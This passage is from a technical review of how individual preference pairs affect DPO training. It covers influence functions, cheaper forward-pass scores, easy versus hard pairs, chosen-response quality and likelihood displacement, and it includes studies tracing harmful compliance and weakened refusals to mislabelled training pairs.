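| Large influence | Fell, then rose | Kept rising |

The small band contains the pairs that push most strongly against the validation direction, so the formula predicts its poor result. The large band's result is surprising. Its average margin kept rising even as the loss got worse, which can happen when a few test pairs with already wide margins gain a lot while the margins of many others shrink. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the pairs in the middle were the most useful and proposed the truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if its influence lies between a lower and an upper cut-off.

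They attribute the failure of the large band to imperfect validation labels. If $v$ is partly wrong, some pairs score highly only because they match its errors. This is plausible, but random errors would normally make high-scoring pairs less valuable than they appear, not worse than average. Redundancy is another possible cause, since pairs with a large influence all push the model in a similar direction, and training on them alone may push it too far.

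"Medium" can also be misleading, because a score near zero has several causes. The model may already separate the pair widely, so the pair receives almost no gradient. Zhang and colleagues place such pairs in the medium band. A pair like A in the example would also score zero. Under the formula, near-zero pairs should hardly affect the validation loss. If they make up much of the medium band, the band's success shows that influence at one checkpoint is a poor guide to longer training.

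In their ICLR 2026 slides, Zhang and colleagues state that a pair can benefit one model and harm another. As evidence, they report that their selection method chose partly different pairs for different models, with more overlap within a model family than between families. This supports the idea that a pair's value depends on the model. It is weaker evidence of harm, since the method may reject a pair that wouldn't harm the model.

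### Replacing gradients with forward passes

Calculating exact influence requires a gradient for every training and validation pair. With 5,000 training pairs, this took 3 hours 17 minutes for the Qwen model and almost 10 hours for the Llama model on one H100 graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues replaced this calculation with two scores that need only forward passes, which compute the probabilities of the given responses but no gradients.

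One score is the implicit margin. The other, called LossDiff, compares the current model with a copy that has had further training on the validation pairs:

$$\text{LossDiff}_i = \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{val}})$$

If the copy is one small gradient step away, so that $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ with learning rate $\eta$, then LossDiff is approximately $\eta\,\nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla L_{\text{val}}$, which is the simplified influence times a constant. In practice, the copy trains for much longer than one step, so the approximation is less accurate. On the Qwen model, the correlation between LossDiff and influence was 0.77.

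The combined method, LossDiff-IRM (IRM stands for implicit reward margin), keeps a pair only if both scores fall in their middle ranges. The forward passes took about 2 minutes for Qwen and 5 minutes for Llama, roughly 100 times less than computing exact influence. These times exclude the training needed to produce the two models. On Pythia 410M, where Zhang and colleagues had enough compute to compare the two methods, pairs selected by exact truncated influence and by LossDiff-IRM gave similar win rates.

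The main experiments used UltraFeedback, split into 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs. Five models of 0.4 to 8 billion parameters were tuned with both DPO and SLiC, the hinge loss, here measured against a reference model. The table shows the DPO runs' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against each model's own SFT version, so the numbers are not comparable with AlpacaEval 2 results against GPT-4-Turbo. The last three columns use the same share of the data as the random selection, between 52% and 64%.

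| Model | All pairs | Random selection | Selected by GPT-4 score gap | Selected by reward-model score gap | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4% | 75.9% | 81.1% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.9% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 69.4% | 71.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 67.1% | 64.0% | 67.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66.2% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 73.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 85.2% |

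Zhang and colleagues report that training on a selected 50–64% of the data raised the win rate by a relative 13.58%, or about 9 percentage points, over training on all pairs, averaged across all models, tests and both losses. The random selections show that using fewer pairs does not explain the gain. Access to the validation pairs does not explain it either, because adding them to the training set gave no consistent improvement.

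LossDiff-IRM's advantage over other selection methods is less consistent. On Qwen3 8B, a method that generates new pairs from the model's own responses beat it on two of the four tests. A method from Huang and colleagues, which combines implicit margins with gaps in outside scores, narrowly beat it on a third.

Zhang and colleagues also trained on the discarded pairs alone. Llama 3.1 8B then won 61.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, far below the 87.1% for the selected pairs but still better than the SFT model. The discarded pairs were therefore less useful than the selected ones but not harmful as a group.

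### Why wide margins can go with large influence

Pairs with wider implicit margins tended to have more influence, even though their gradient weights were smaller. On Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation between margin and influence reached 0.67. A pair with a margin of 2 has more influence than a pair with a margin of 0 only if the dot product of its gradient difference with the validation direction is more than four times as large.

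The formulas suggest why this happens. At the start of DPO, every weight is one half. One step of plain gradient descent on all $N$ training pairs gives pair $j$ an implicit margin of approximately

$$m_j \approx \eta\,\beta\,(d_j \cdot \bar v), \qquad \bar v = \frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average push from the training pairs. If the training and validation pairs come from the same dataset, $\bar v$ and $v$ are nearly the same. A pair's margin and its influence are then both proportional to $d_j \cdot v$, so they rank the pairs in almost the same order. A wide early margin suggests that many other pairs train the model to make the same distinction, and that the validation set contains more pairs like them.

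A negative early margin means the pair conflicts with the rest of the data, so its influence is also negative. A wrong label can cause this, but so can a correct label for an unusual preference.

The relationship between a pair's margin and its influence should weaken as training continues. Once the margin is very wide, the pair's weight and influence are both close to zero. After several passes, the margin also reflects how well the model has memorised the pair. By the fifth pass, the correlation on Llama had fallen to 0.06, so a wide margin is useful evidence of influence only early in training.

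### How much depends on the validation set

A pair's influence score depends on the target it is measured against. If the validation pairs reward brevity, a pair that trains the model to be thorough gets a negative score, even if users would value thoroughness. One example can also have several effects. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found that individual SFT examples often shifted features of a model's refusal behaviour that they were not meant to affect.

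Random errors in the validation labels seem to matter less than a biased choice of validation pairs could. Zhang and colleagues flipped 10–40% of the validation labels and reselected the training pairs. With 40% flipped, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 87.1% to 80.4%, still above the 78.4% it reached when trained on all pairs.

The formula may explain this. If all validation pairs have the same weight, flipping 40% of them at random shrinks the average to about 20% of its original length but leaves its direction roughly unchanged. Systematic errors, such as those of a judge that always prefers longer answers, would not cancel out and would turn $v$ towards the bias.

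### Pruning reward-model data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, kept an estimate of the Hessian instead of replacing it with the identity matrix. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. To reduce the computation, they trained only an adapter with 0.12% of the model's parameters and used an iterative method that avoids building the full Hessian. They scored each training pair by its average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful pairs, and retrained from the original checkpoint.

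Removing 10% of the pairs raised accuracy the most, by 1.5%. The test set had only 1,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the gain was not statistically significant. The data were also unusually hard to judge, because the reward model saw the summaries without the texts they summarised.

The plain gradient dot product did about as well as random choice at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than the full influence function at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs that the dot product ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, whereas removing the top 30% ranked by the influence function left it at about 56%.

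Curvature matters because the inverse Hessian reduces the effect of a gradient in directions where the training loss curves sharply and increases it where the loss is flat. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same gradient product counts 100 times as much in the flatter one. The DPO studies weight all directions equally, which can change how pairs are ranked. But Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also report that the two methods identified largely the same pairs as worst, which is hard to reconcile with such different results from removing them. Their results come from one small dataset, so they don't settle how much curvature matters.

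### Tracing an unwanted behaviour to its pairs

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced an unwanted behaviour to part of a real DPO dataset and checked the result by retraining. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests when they came with an unrelated, harmless instruction, whereas the SFT version almost never did.

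The method compares activations, the model's internal numerical representations of text, instead of gradients. For each of the 378,341 training pairs, it runs both responses through the SFT model and subtracts the average activation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. It then computes a similar difference between harmful responses from the DPO model and harmless ones from the SFT model, averaged over 150 prompts. It ranks the pairs by the cosine of the angle between their difference and this average. Pairs whose difference points most nearly in the same direction as the average rank highest, regardless of the size of the difference.

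In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. The developers had created these pairs unintentionally by sampling responses from 20 models and grading them with GPT-4o, a process that apparently favoured the wrong response in these cases.

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels, and ran DPO again from the SFT checkpoint. The table shows the share of harmful responses to 120 test prompts, with 100 responses to each. With the original data, the share was 7.63%.

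| How they ranked the pairs | Removed 3,000 | Removed 12,000 | Removed 30,000 | Swapped 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Activation direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Judge model's rating of harm | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

All three targeted rankings beat random removal at every size, which is strong evidence that the pairs they identified helped cause the behaviour. The differences between the three are less certain, because the published confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, and random removal alone produced results 1.5 points apart.

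The retraining removed pairs in groups, so it cannot show that each removed pair mattered. When a judge model chose the pairs, removing 3,000 cut the harmful rate by more than half, and removing 30,000 did not lower it further. Most of the extra 27,000 probably had little to do with the behaviour.

Even swapping labels at random reduced the harmful rate to 4.96%, perhaps because contradictory labels weakened DPO in general. The score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, also fell from 72.5% to about 68% after 30,000 swaps, whether Xiao and Aranguri chose the pairs at random or by activation direction. Removing pairs did not noticeably reduce the score.

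Ranking all the pairs by activations cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge model. Activations also helped Xiao and Aranguri notice the problem. They grouped test prompts and training pairs with similar activation differences, and one group linked newly harmful answers to the mislabelled pairs. A judge can rate pairs for harm only if someone already suspects harm is the problem. The study covers one behaviour in one model family, because few developers release the data and checkpoints needed to repeat it.

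### Why influences do not add up

Scoring pairs one at a time can misrepresent their effect as a group. If a dataset contains two copies of the same pair, removing either one changes little because the model still trains on the other, but removing both may change a lot. This problem affects exact leave-one-out retraining as well as influence functions.

Adding pairs causes the opposite error. Suppose a model's only parameter, $\theta$, starts at 0 and its validation loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$. Each of three identical pairs raises $\theta$ by 0.5.

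| Pairs added | $\theta$ | Validation loss | Loss predicted by adding influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | −1.0 |

Judging by the slope at the starting point, each pair should lower the loss by 0.5. But the second pair lowers it less than the first, and the third raises it by pushing the parameter past the best value. Something similar might explain why the loss first fell and then rose when Zhang and colleagues trained on the large-influence band.

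Heo and colleagues correct for this by adding a second-order term. If a group of examples moves the parameters by $\delta$, they estimate the change in the validation loss as

$$\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_{\text{val}}\,\delta$$

where $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The extra term contains a contribution from every pair of examples in the group. It is positive when two examples have similar effects, so it reduces the predicted benefit of near-duplicates. In the one-parameter example, it gives exactly the right loss in every row.

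They tested the correction on small image classifiers and regression models, which they could retrain without each group. In all six settings, it matched the actual effects of removal better than the plain sum did. They then used it to select 5% of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks.

| Selection method | GSM8K | Average over seven tasks |
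|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 63.0 |
| Highest individual influence | 19.4% | 57.3 |
| Influence with the correction | 52.7% | 66.9 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence worked worse than choosing at random. In the experiments with small classifiers, this rule selected examples from only a few classes. The language-model experiment trained the model to imitate single responses, so it does not show how large the effect would be for preference pairs. The same redundancy could easily arise with pairs, because the most influential pairs early in DPO have much the same effect on the model as many others.

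## Do the gains come mainly from easy pairs?

Models usually improve more from easy pairs than from the same number of hard ones, and training on the easy pairs alone often gives higher win rates than training on the full dataset. This holds in experiments with several measures of difficulty, but the reason is less certain. Pairs with wide score gaps also tend to have better chosen responses, which can account for much of their advantage. Some of the reported gains shrink or disappear when the test corrects for answer length.

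### Subsets of equal size

The simplest fair comparison keeps the number of pairs constant. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three bands by score gap, drew 5,000 random pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each set with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the win rate fell as the gaps narrowed, both with and without the length correction. The training loss also fell faster on the wide-gap pairs, but that only shows how easily the model fits them.

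*Less is More* found that pairs can be easy to fit and still make the model worse. It tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs at a time from three datasets. It ranked the pairs either by a reward model's score gap or by the implicit margin from a small model that had already been through some DPO, then selected those with the most positive values, the values closest to zero or the most negative values. A negative value means that the rejected response scored higher on that measure. The table shows win rates with GPT-4 as the judge. The UltraFeedback win rates come from the original AlpacaEval, which compares the model with an older opponent than AlpacaEval 2 does.

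| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Score gap, most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Score gap, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Score gap, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
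| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

By both measures, the most negative pairs gave the worst model on every dataset, although the training loss fell about as fast on them as on the most positive pairs. Pairs near zero gave worse models than random pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points.

The easiest pairs by each measure, those with the most positive values, beat random pairs in only four of the six comparisons. On HH-RLHF, pairs with wide score gaps did slightly worse than random pairs, perhaps because the reward model had not learned the kind of preference in that dataset. On the Reddit summaries, pairs with wide implicit margins did much worse than random ones.

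The full dataset did worse than 2,000 random pairs on both the summaries and UltraFeedback. A small subset can evidently beat the full dataset because of its size, whatever the difficulty of its pairs, so a comparison between a selected subset and the full dataset should also include a random subset of the same size.

### The easiest tenth

Because each measure fails somewhere, *Less is More* combines them. It maps each margin onto a scale from 0 to 1, cutting off extreme values, and treats the result as the probability that the label is right. For two measures with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the combined probability is

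$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two values of 0.9 give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.5, so a pair ranks near the top only if neither measure gives it a low value. The formula assumes the two measures' errors are independent.

The main experiments used this score to select 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the dataset. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B. "Llama pairs" have UltraFeedback prompts, but the Instruct model wrote both responses.

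| Training pairs | Base, UltraFeedback | Instruct, UltraFeedback | Base, Llama pairs | Instruct, Llama pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 22.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Random tenth | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Widest score gaps | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Widest implicit margins | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| Highest combined score | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Full dataset | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

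The selected tenth beat a random tenth by 5 to 10 points. Both runs used the same number of pairs, so this is good evidence that the model learns more from each selected pair. The selected tenth's lead over the full dataset was smaller, at 1 to 4 points. That lead could mean the other 90% of the pairs do harm, but the full runs also took about ten times as many training steps.

The paper summarises its gains over the full dataset as 3 to 8 points, but that range mixes length-controlled and uncontrolled win rates. Across all seven combinations of model and dataset, the gains were 0.2 to 8.0 points with length control and 1.8 to 5.5 without it. The selected pairs also beat the full dataset under three other objectives, including IPO and SLiC. When training ran for three rounds with newly generated pairs, keeping 5,000 of every 20,000 pairs raised the Instruct model's final length-controlled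 win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%.

### Leaving out the hard pairs

Gao and colleagues make the stronger claim that hard pairs do harm. In their experiments on UltraFeedback with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the win rate was 9.4% lower when the training data included the pairs with high validation loss.

Selective DPO ranks the pairs by validation loss, keeps those with the lowest losses (half of UltraFeedback), and trains on them from easiest to hardest. The ranking needs six auxiliary models, each trained on half the data, so it takes as much compute as three passes over the full dataset.

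To test whether the order of the pairs mattered, the study compared three runs: all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest 50–60% in random order. The easy pairs gave similar results whether sorted or shuffled, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. All three runs used the learning rate tuned for the first, so the tuning did not favour selection.

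Three further tests, all with Mistral 7B on Argilla-7k, looked for other explanations:

- **Wrong labels.** Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the decline.
- **A sudden change in the data.** A model that trains on easy pairs and then meets only hard ones might forget what it has learned. Gao and colleagues therefore added some randomly chosen pairs to every batch of the sorted run, but this did not help.
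- **The learning rate.** Raising or lowering it neither reduced the decline nor delayed it.

These tests cover one model and one small, fairly clean dataset. Hard pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, so wrong labels may explain more of the harm there.

The pairs that Gao and colleagues print suggest a mixture of causes. In the three easiest, the rejected response uses a childish voice full of giggles and bounces, while the chosen one answers the question. Near the 60% mark, where performance began to fall, the labels are correct but the tasks are hard, such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. In at least two of the three hardest pairs, the label looks wrong. In one of these, the chosen response is gushing and childish, and the rejected response is just the correct answer, "Yes." A model that has learned from the easy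 pairs to avoid this style will have a high loss on such a pair.

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, treated one reward model's scores as the truth and measured a pair's difficulty by the gap between this oracle's scores for the two responses. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, for training reward models and for tuning language models with DPO or GRPO. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute. If the labels follow the oracle, none are wrong, so label errors cannot fully explain the advantage of easy pairs. The advantage also persisted when the reward estimates were noisy.

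For reward models, *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* gives a theoretical reason to favor easy pairs. When the differences between responses are larger and more consistent, the loss on a limited dataset more accurately estimates the loss on all possible data. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports conflicting evidence for GRPO, where the prompts that were hardest for the base model gave the largest gains.

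### Larger models can use harder pairs

Gao and colleagues propose that hard pairs do harm when they exceed a model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, adding pairs in order from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to the win rates to find the curve's peak.

| Model size | Share of pairs at the peak |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
| 7 billion parameters | 71% |
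| 14 billion parameters | 81% |

The trend is clear, but using more of the data also adds training steps. The larger model may tolerate harder pairs or just longer training.

Other results support this. Wibisono and colleagues found that the advantage of easy pairs was greatest for smaller base models. In *Less is More*, training on a selected tenth of the data raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen 2.5 by 6.5 points at 7 billion parameters but by only 0.2 at 14 billion. Without the length correction, the larger model still gained 2.9 points.

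A pair's difficulty carries over only partly from one model size to another. When Gao and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model using a difficulty ranking from 3-billion-parameter models, the ranking helped, but less than a ranking from 7-billion-parameter models did.

### Do the gains survive a different test?

Gao and colleagues report that Selective DPO improves on DPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16 percentage points. Pang and colleagues later ran Selective DPO using the published validation losses, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judges differ, so only comparisons within a row are useful.

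| Source | Model and data | Length-controlled, DPO → Selective DPO | Raw, DPO → Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 15.1% → 27.1% | 12.5% → 28.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.2% → 24.9% | 15.5% → 25.3% |
| Pang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1% → 3.9% | 4.7% → 5.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4% → 8.9% | 16.8% → 30.4% |
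| Pang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4% → 3.1% | 3.6% → 5.6% |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Argilla-7k | 2.9% → 3.6% | 12.2% → 5.2% |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, its own responses | 19.5% → 3.3% | 20.3% → 1.1% |

The clearest reason for caution is that, for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, selection in the rerun nearly doubled the raw win rate but slightly lowered the length-controlled one. The judge may therefore have been rewarding longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge Selective DPO tends to produce. Their own length-controlled gains, 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, are smaller than the raw gains but still large.

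The Instruct model's collapse to 1.1% looks more like a failed training run than an effect of difficulty, but it shows that the method can be fragile when someone else runs it. In the original comparison, Gao and colleagues took the DPO results from the earlier SimPO paper but tuned the learning rate for Selective DPO. They also chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after seeing win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, which gives their method a further advantage on that test.

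Tests with fixed answers give a less favourable picture. On the school mathematics of GSM8K, Selective DPO scored below DPO with all four models.

| Model | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for Mistral's drop. Mathematical questions are often among the hard pairs, so the selection removes them. The tuned model also tended to give correct answers in a conversational style that the test's scoring did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back to 28.6%. In their rerun, Pang and colleagues found much smaller changes, with Mistral falling from 30.5% to 28.5% and Llama staying the same.

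Easy pairs may therefore teach the qualities that judges notice in general conversation, such as a suitable tone and a direct answer. A developer who tests only on AlpacaEval 2 would miss a drop in mathematics performance.

### The quality of the chosen response

A wide score gap requires a good chosen response. On a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 3 is possible only if the chosen response scores at least 4, while a gap of 0.2 can occur between two poor responses. The chosen responses probably also differed in quality across the bands of score gaps that Pang and colleagues compared.

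Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They gave each prompt five responses, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had been through SFT. Each result is an average of three runs. With UltraFeedback prompts, choosing the best response and rejecting the worst gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Rejecting the second-best response instead of the worst lowered the rate to 33.6%. Choosing the second-worst response instead of the best, while still rejecting the worst, lowered it much more, to 25.8%.

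Pairs of the best and second-best responses reached 33.6%, compared with 30.9% for pairs of the second-best and worst. A rule that kept the pairs with the widest gaps would probably have selected the less useful set.

A second experiment used six datasets, each with a different combination of how good the chosen response was and how far it scored above the rejected one. The scores come from the reward model, and higher is better even when the scores are negative.

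| Average score of chosen responses | Average score gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The win rate falls as the chosen responses get worse. With the same chosen responses, a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. With similar gaps, better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points. But even the narrowest average gap was 1.34, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs that are almost tied.

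SFT on the chosen responses alone raised Tülu's win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%. A form of DPO that used the same chosen responses, and sampled the rejected ones from the model during training, raised it only slightly more, to 37.6%. Much of the gain from preference tuning can therefore come from imitating good responses rather than from comparing them with worse ones.

This depends on the examples being good enough to imitate. When Pang and colleagues ran SFT on UltraFeedback's own chosen responses, two models had length-controlled win rates of 0.3% and 2.9%, compared with 9.4% and 5.1% for DPO. They suggest that these responses are poor examples to imitate because the dataset was built for comparisons. They also ran DPO on 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical scores. The results were similar whether both responses were good or both were bad. Because the scores were tied, the labels were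 arbitrary, and a good response was as likely to be pushed down as up.

The quality of the chosen responses is a weaker explanation for the results of Gao and colleagues, who selected pairs by validation loss. When they divided the pairs into easy, medium and hard, the scores of the chosen responses overlapped heavily across the three groups, as did the score gaps and response lengths. But Pang and colleagues found a clear relationship between score gap and validation loss on UltraFeedback, so quality may still contribute.

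### Can a model outgrow its chosen responses?

Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen responses limit how good the tuned model can become. Their argument starts from the policy that would minimise the DPO loss if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt were drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

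Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities that a response appears as the chosen one and as the rejected one. If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ cancels with the reference model's probability. The ideal policy is then $\pi_w$, so the model learns to write like the chosen responses but no better than them.

At the usual values of beta, the same formula allows the model to exaggerate the difference between the chosen and rejected responses and move beyond both sets. Suppose a kind of response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. With a beta of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies its probability by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling.

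An experiment in the RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, a set of slides, suggests that this happens in practice. It also used Tülu 3 8B, which scored 76.0% on GSM8K before tuning. The chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 75.7%, and the rejected ones from a 1-billion-parameter model that scored 44.4%. SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered Tülu's score to 70.3%, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.5%. Since the model that wrote the chosen responses was no better at mathematics than Tülu, the improvement must have come from the contrast with the rejected ones.

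## Why can training on hard pairs do harm?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Hard pairs may have more wrong labels, reduce the probability of the chosen response, push probability onto outputs that were already likely, or exceed the model's ability. None of these explains all the results. Reducing the probability of the chosen response has clearly done harm in safety training, but there is little evidence that it explains the drop in performance in general conversation. The harm also depends on the loss function, because the closest pairs in UltraFeedback seem to help when the model only imitates their chosen responses.

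### Wrong labels

When two responses are close in quality, a small scoring error can reverse their order. Suppose the errors in the score gap follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They would reverse a true gap of 0.2 about 42% of the time, but a true gap of 2 only about 2% of the time. Under DPO, the reversed pairs keep large gradient weights.

*Less is More* analyses how such errors affect the reward a model learns. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights the model learns, and adds a random error to the reward gap before the label is drawn. For example, with a true gap of 2 and no error, the better response wins 88% of the time. If an error is equally likely to raise or lower the gap by 2, the better response wins 98% of the time when the gap is raised and 50% when it is lowered, or 74% on average. The model is trained only on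 the labels, and the gap that best fits a 74% win rate is 1.05, about half the true one. The errors pull the learned weights towards zero, which the paper calls parameter shrinkage.

Selecting pairs with wide recorded gaps instead inflates the weights. Few of these pairs have reversed labels, and many have errors that happened to widen the gap, so the preferences look stronger than they are. If some set of weights ranks every selected pair correctly, doubling those weights always lowers the loss. The paper argues that this inflation can offset the shrinkage, but that training then needs regularisation or early stopping to keep the weights from growing too large.

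Shrinking the learned rewards may not do much harm by itself. The ideal DPO policy depends on the reward divided by beta, so halving every learned reward has the same effect as doubling beta. A developer could compensate by lowering beta. Systematic errors, such as a judge's bias towards long answers, are more damaging because they change which responses the model prefers.

The analysis does not measure how many close pairs have wrong labels. The label-flipping test by Gao and colleagues and the oracle experiments by Wibisono and colleagues suggest that wrong labels are only part of the problem.

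### When the chosen response loses probability

Pang and colleagues suggest that close pairs do harm through likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable during training. DPO allows this as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. The mechanism is simplest when each response is a single token.

A language model represents the preceding text as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another list for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its list and the hidden embedding, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

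Suppose each list is one number that measures how negative the word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". The direction from "Never" to "No" is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which also points towards "Yes". If training moves the hidden embedding by −2, the probabilities change as follows.

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −2 | 85% | 23.5% |
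| Never (rejected) | −3 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Yes | +2 | 5% | 75.5% |

Before training, "No" was 8.5 times as probable as "Never". After training, it is 23 times as probable, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-token responses and averaged the largest fall in the chosen token's probability over ten runs. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Displacement is therefore harmless when the probability moves to responses with the same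 meaning.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

Here $S_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all tokens of the chosen response, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

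Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived a condition of the same form for any model. After one small gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response loses probability if

$$u_w \cdot u_l > \lVert u_w \rVert^2$$

where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. If $u_w$ has length 10, $u_l$ has length 20 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the left side is 120 and the right side is 100, so the chosen response becomes less likely. If both gradients had length 10, it could not lose probability at any angle. Similarity alone is therefore not enough, and the rejected response must also have the longer gradient. This fits Razin and colleagues' observation that in pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response is often the longer one.

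Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score by training models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in its ranking. In every model, the probability of the chosen responses fell further for sets with higher scores, and it rose for the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so two responses can share most of their words without causing it.

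### Refusals that made a model less safe

The clearest evidence of harm comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with the sole aim of making them refuse unsafe prompts. They sampled two responses to each prompt and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model's scores determined which was preferred. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%.

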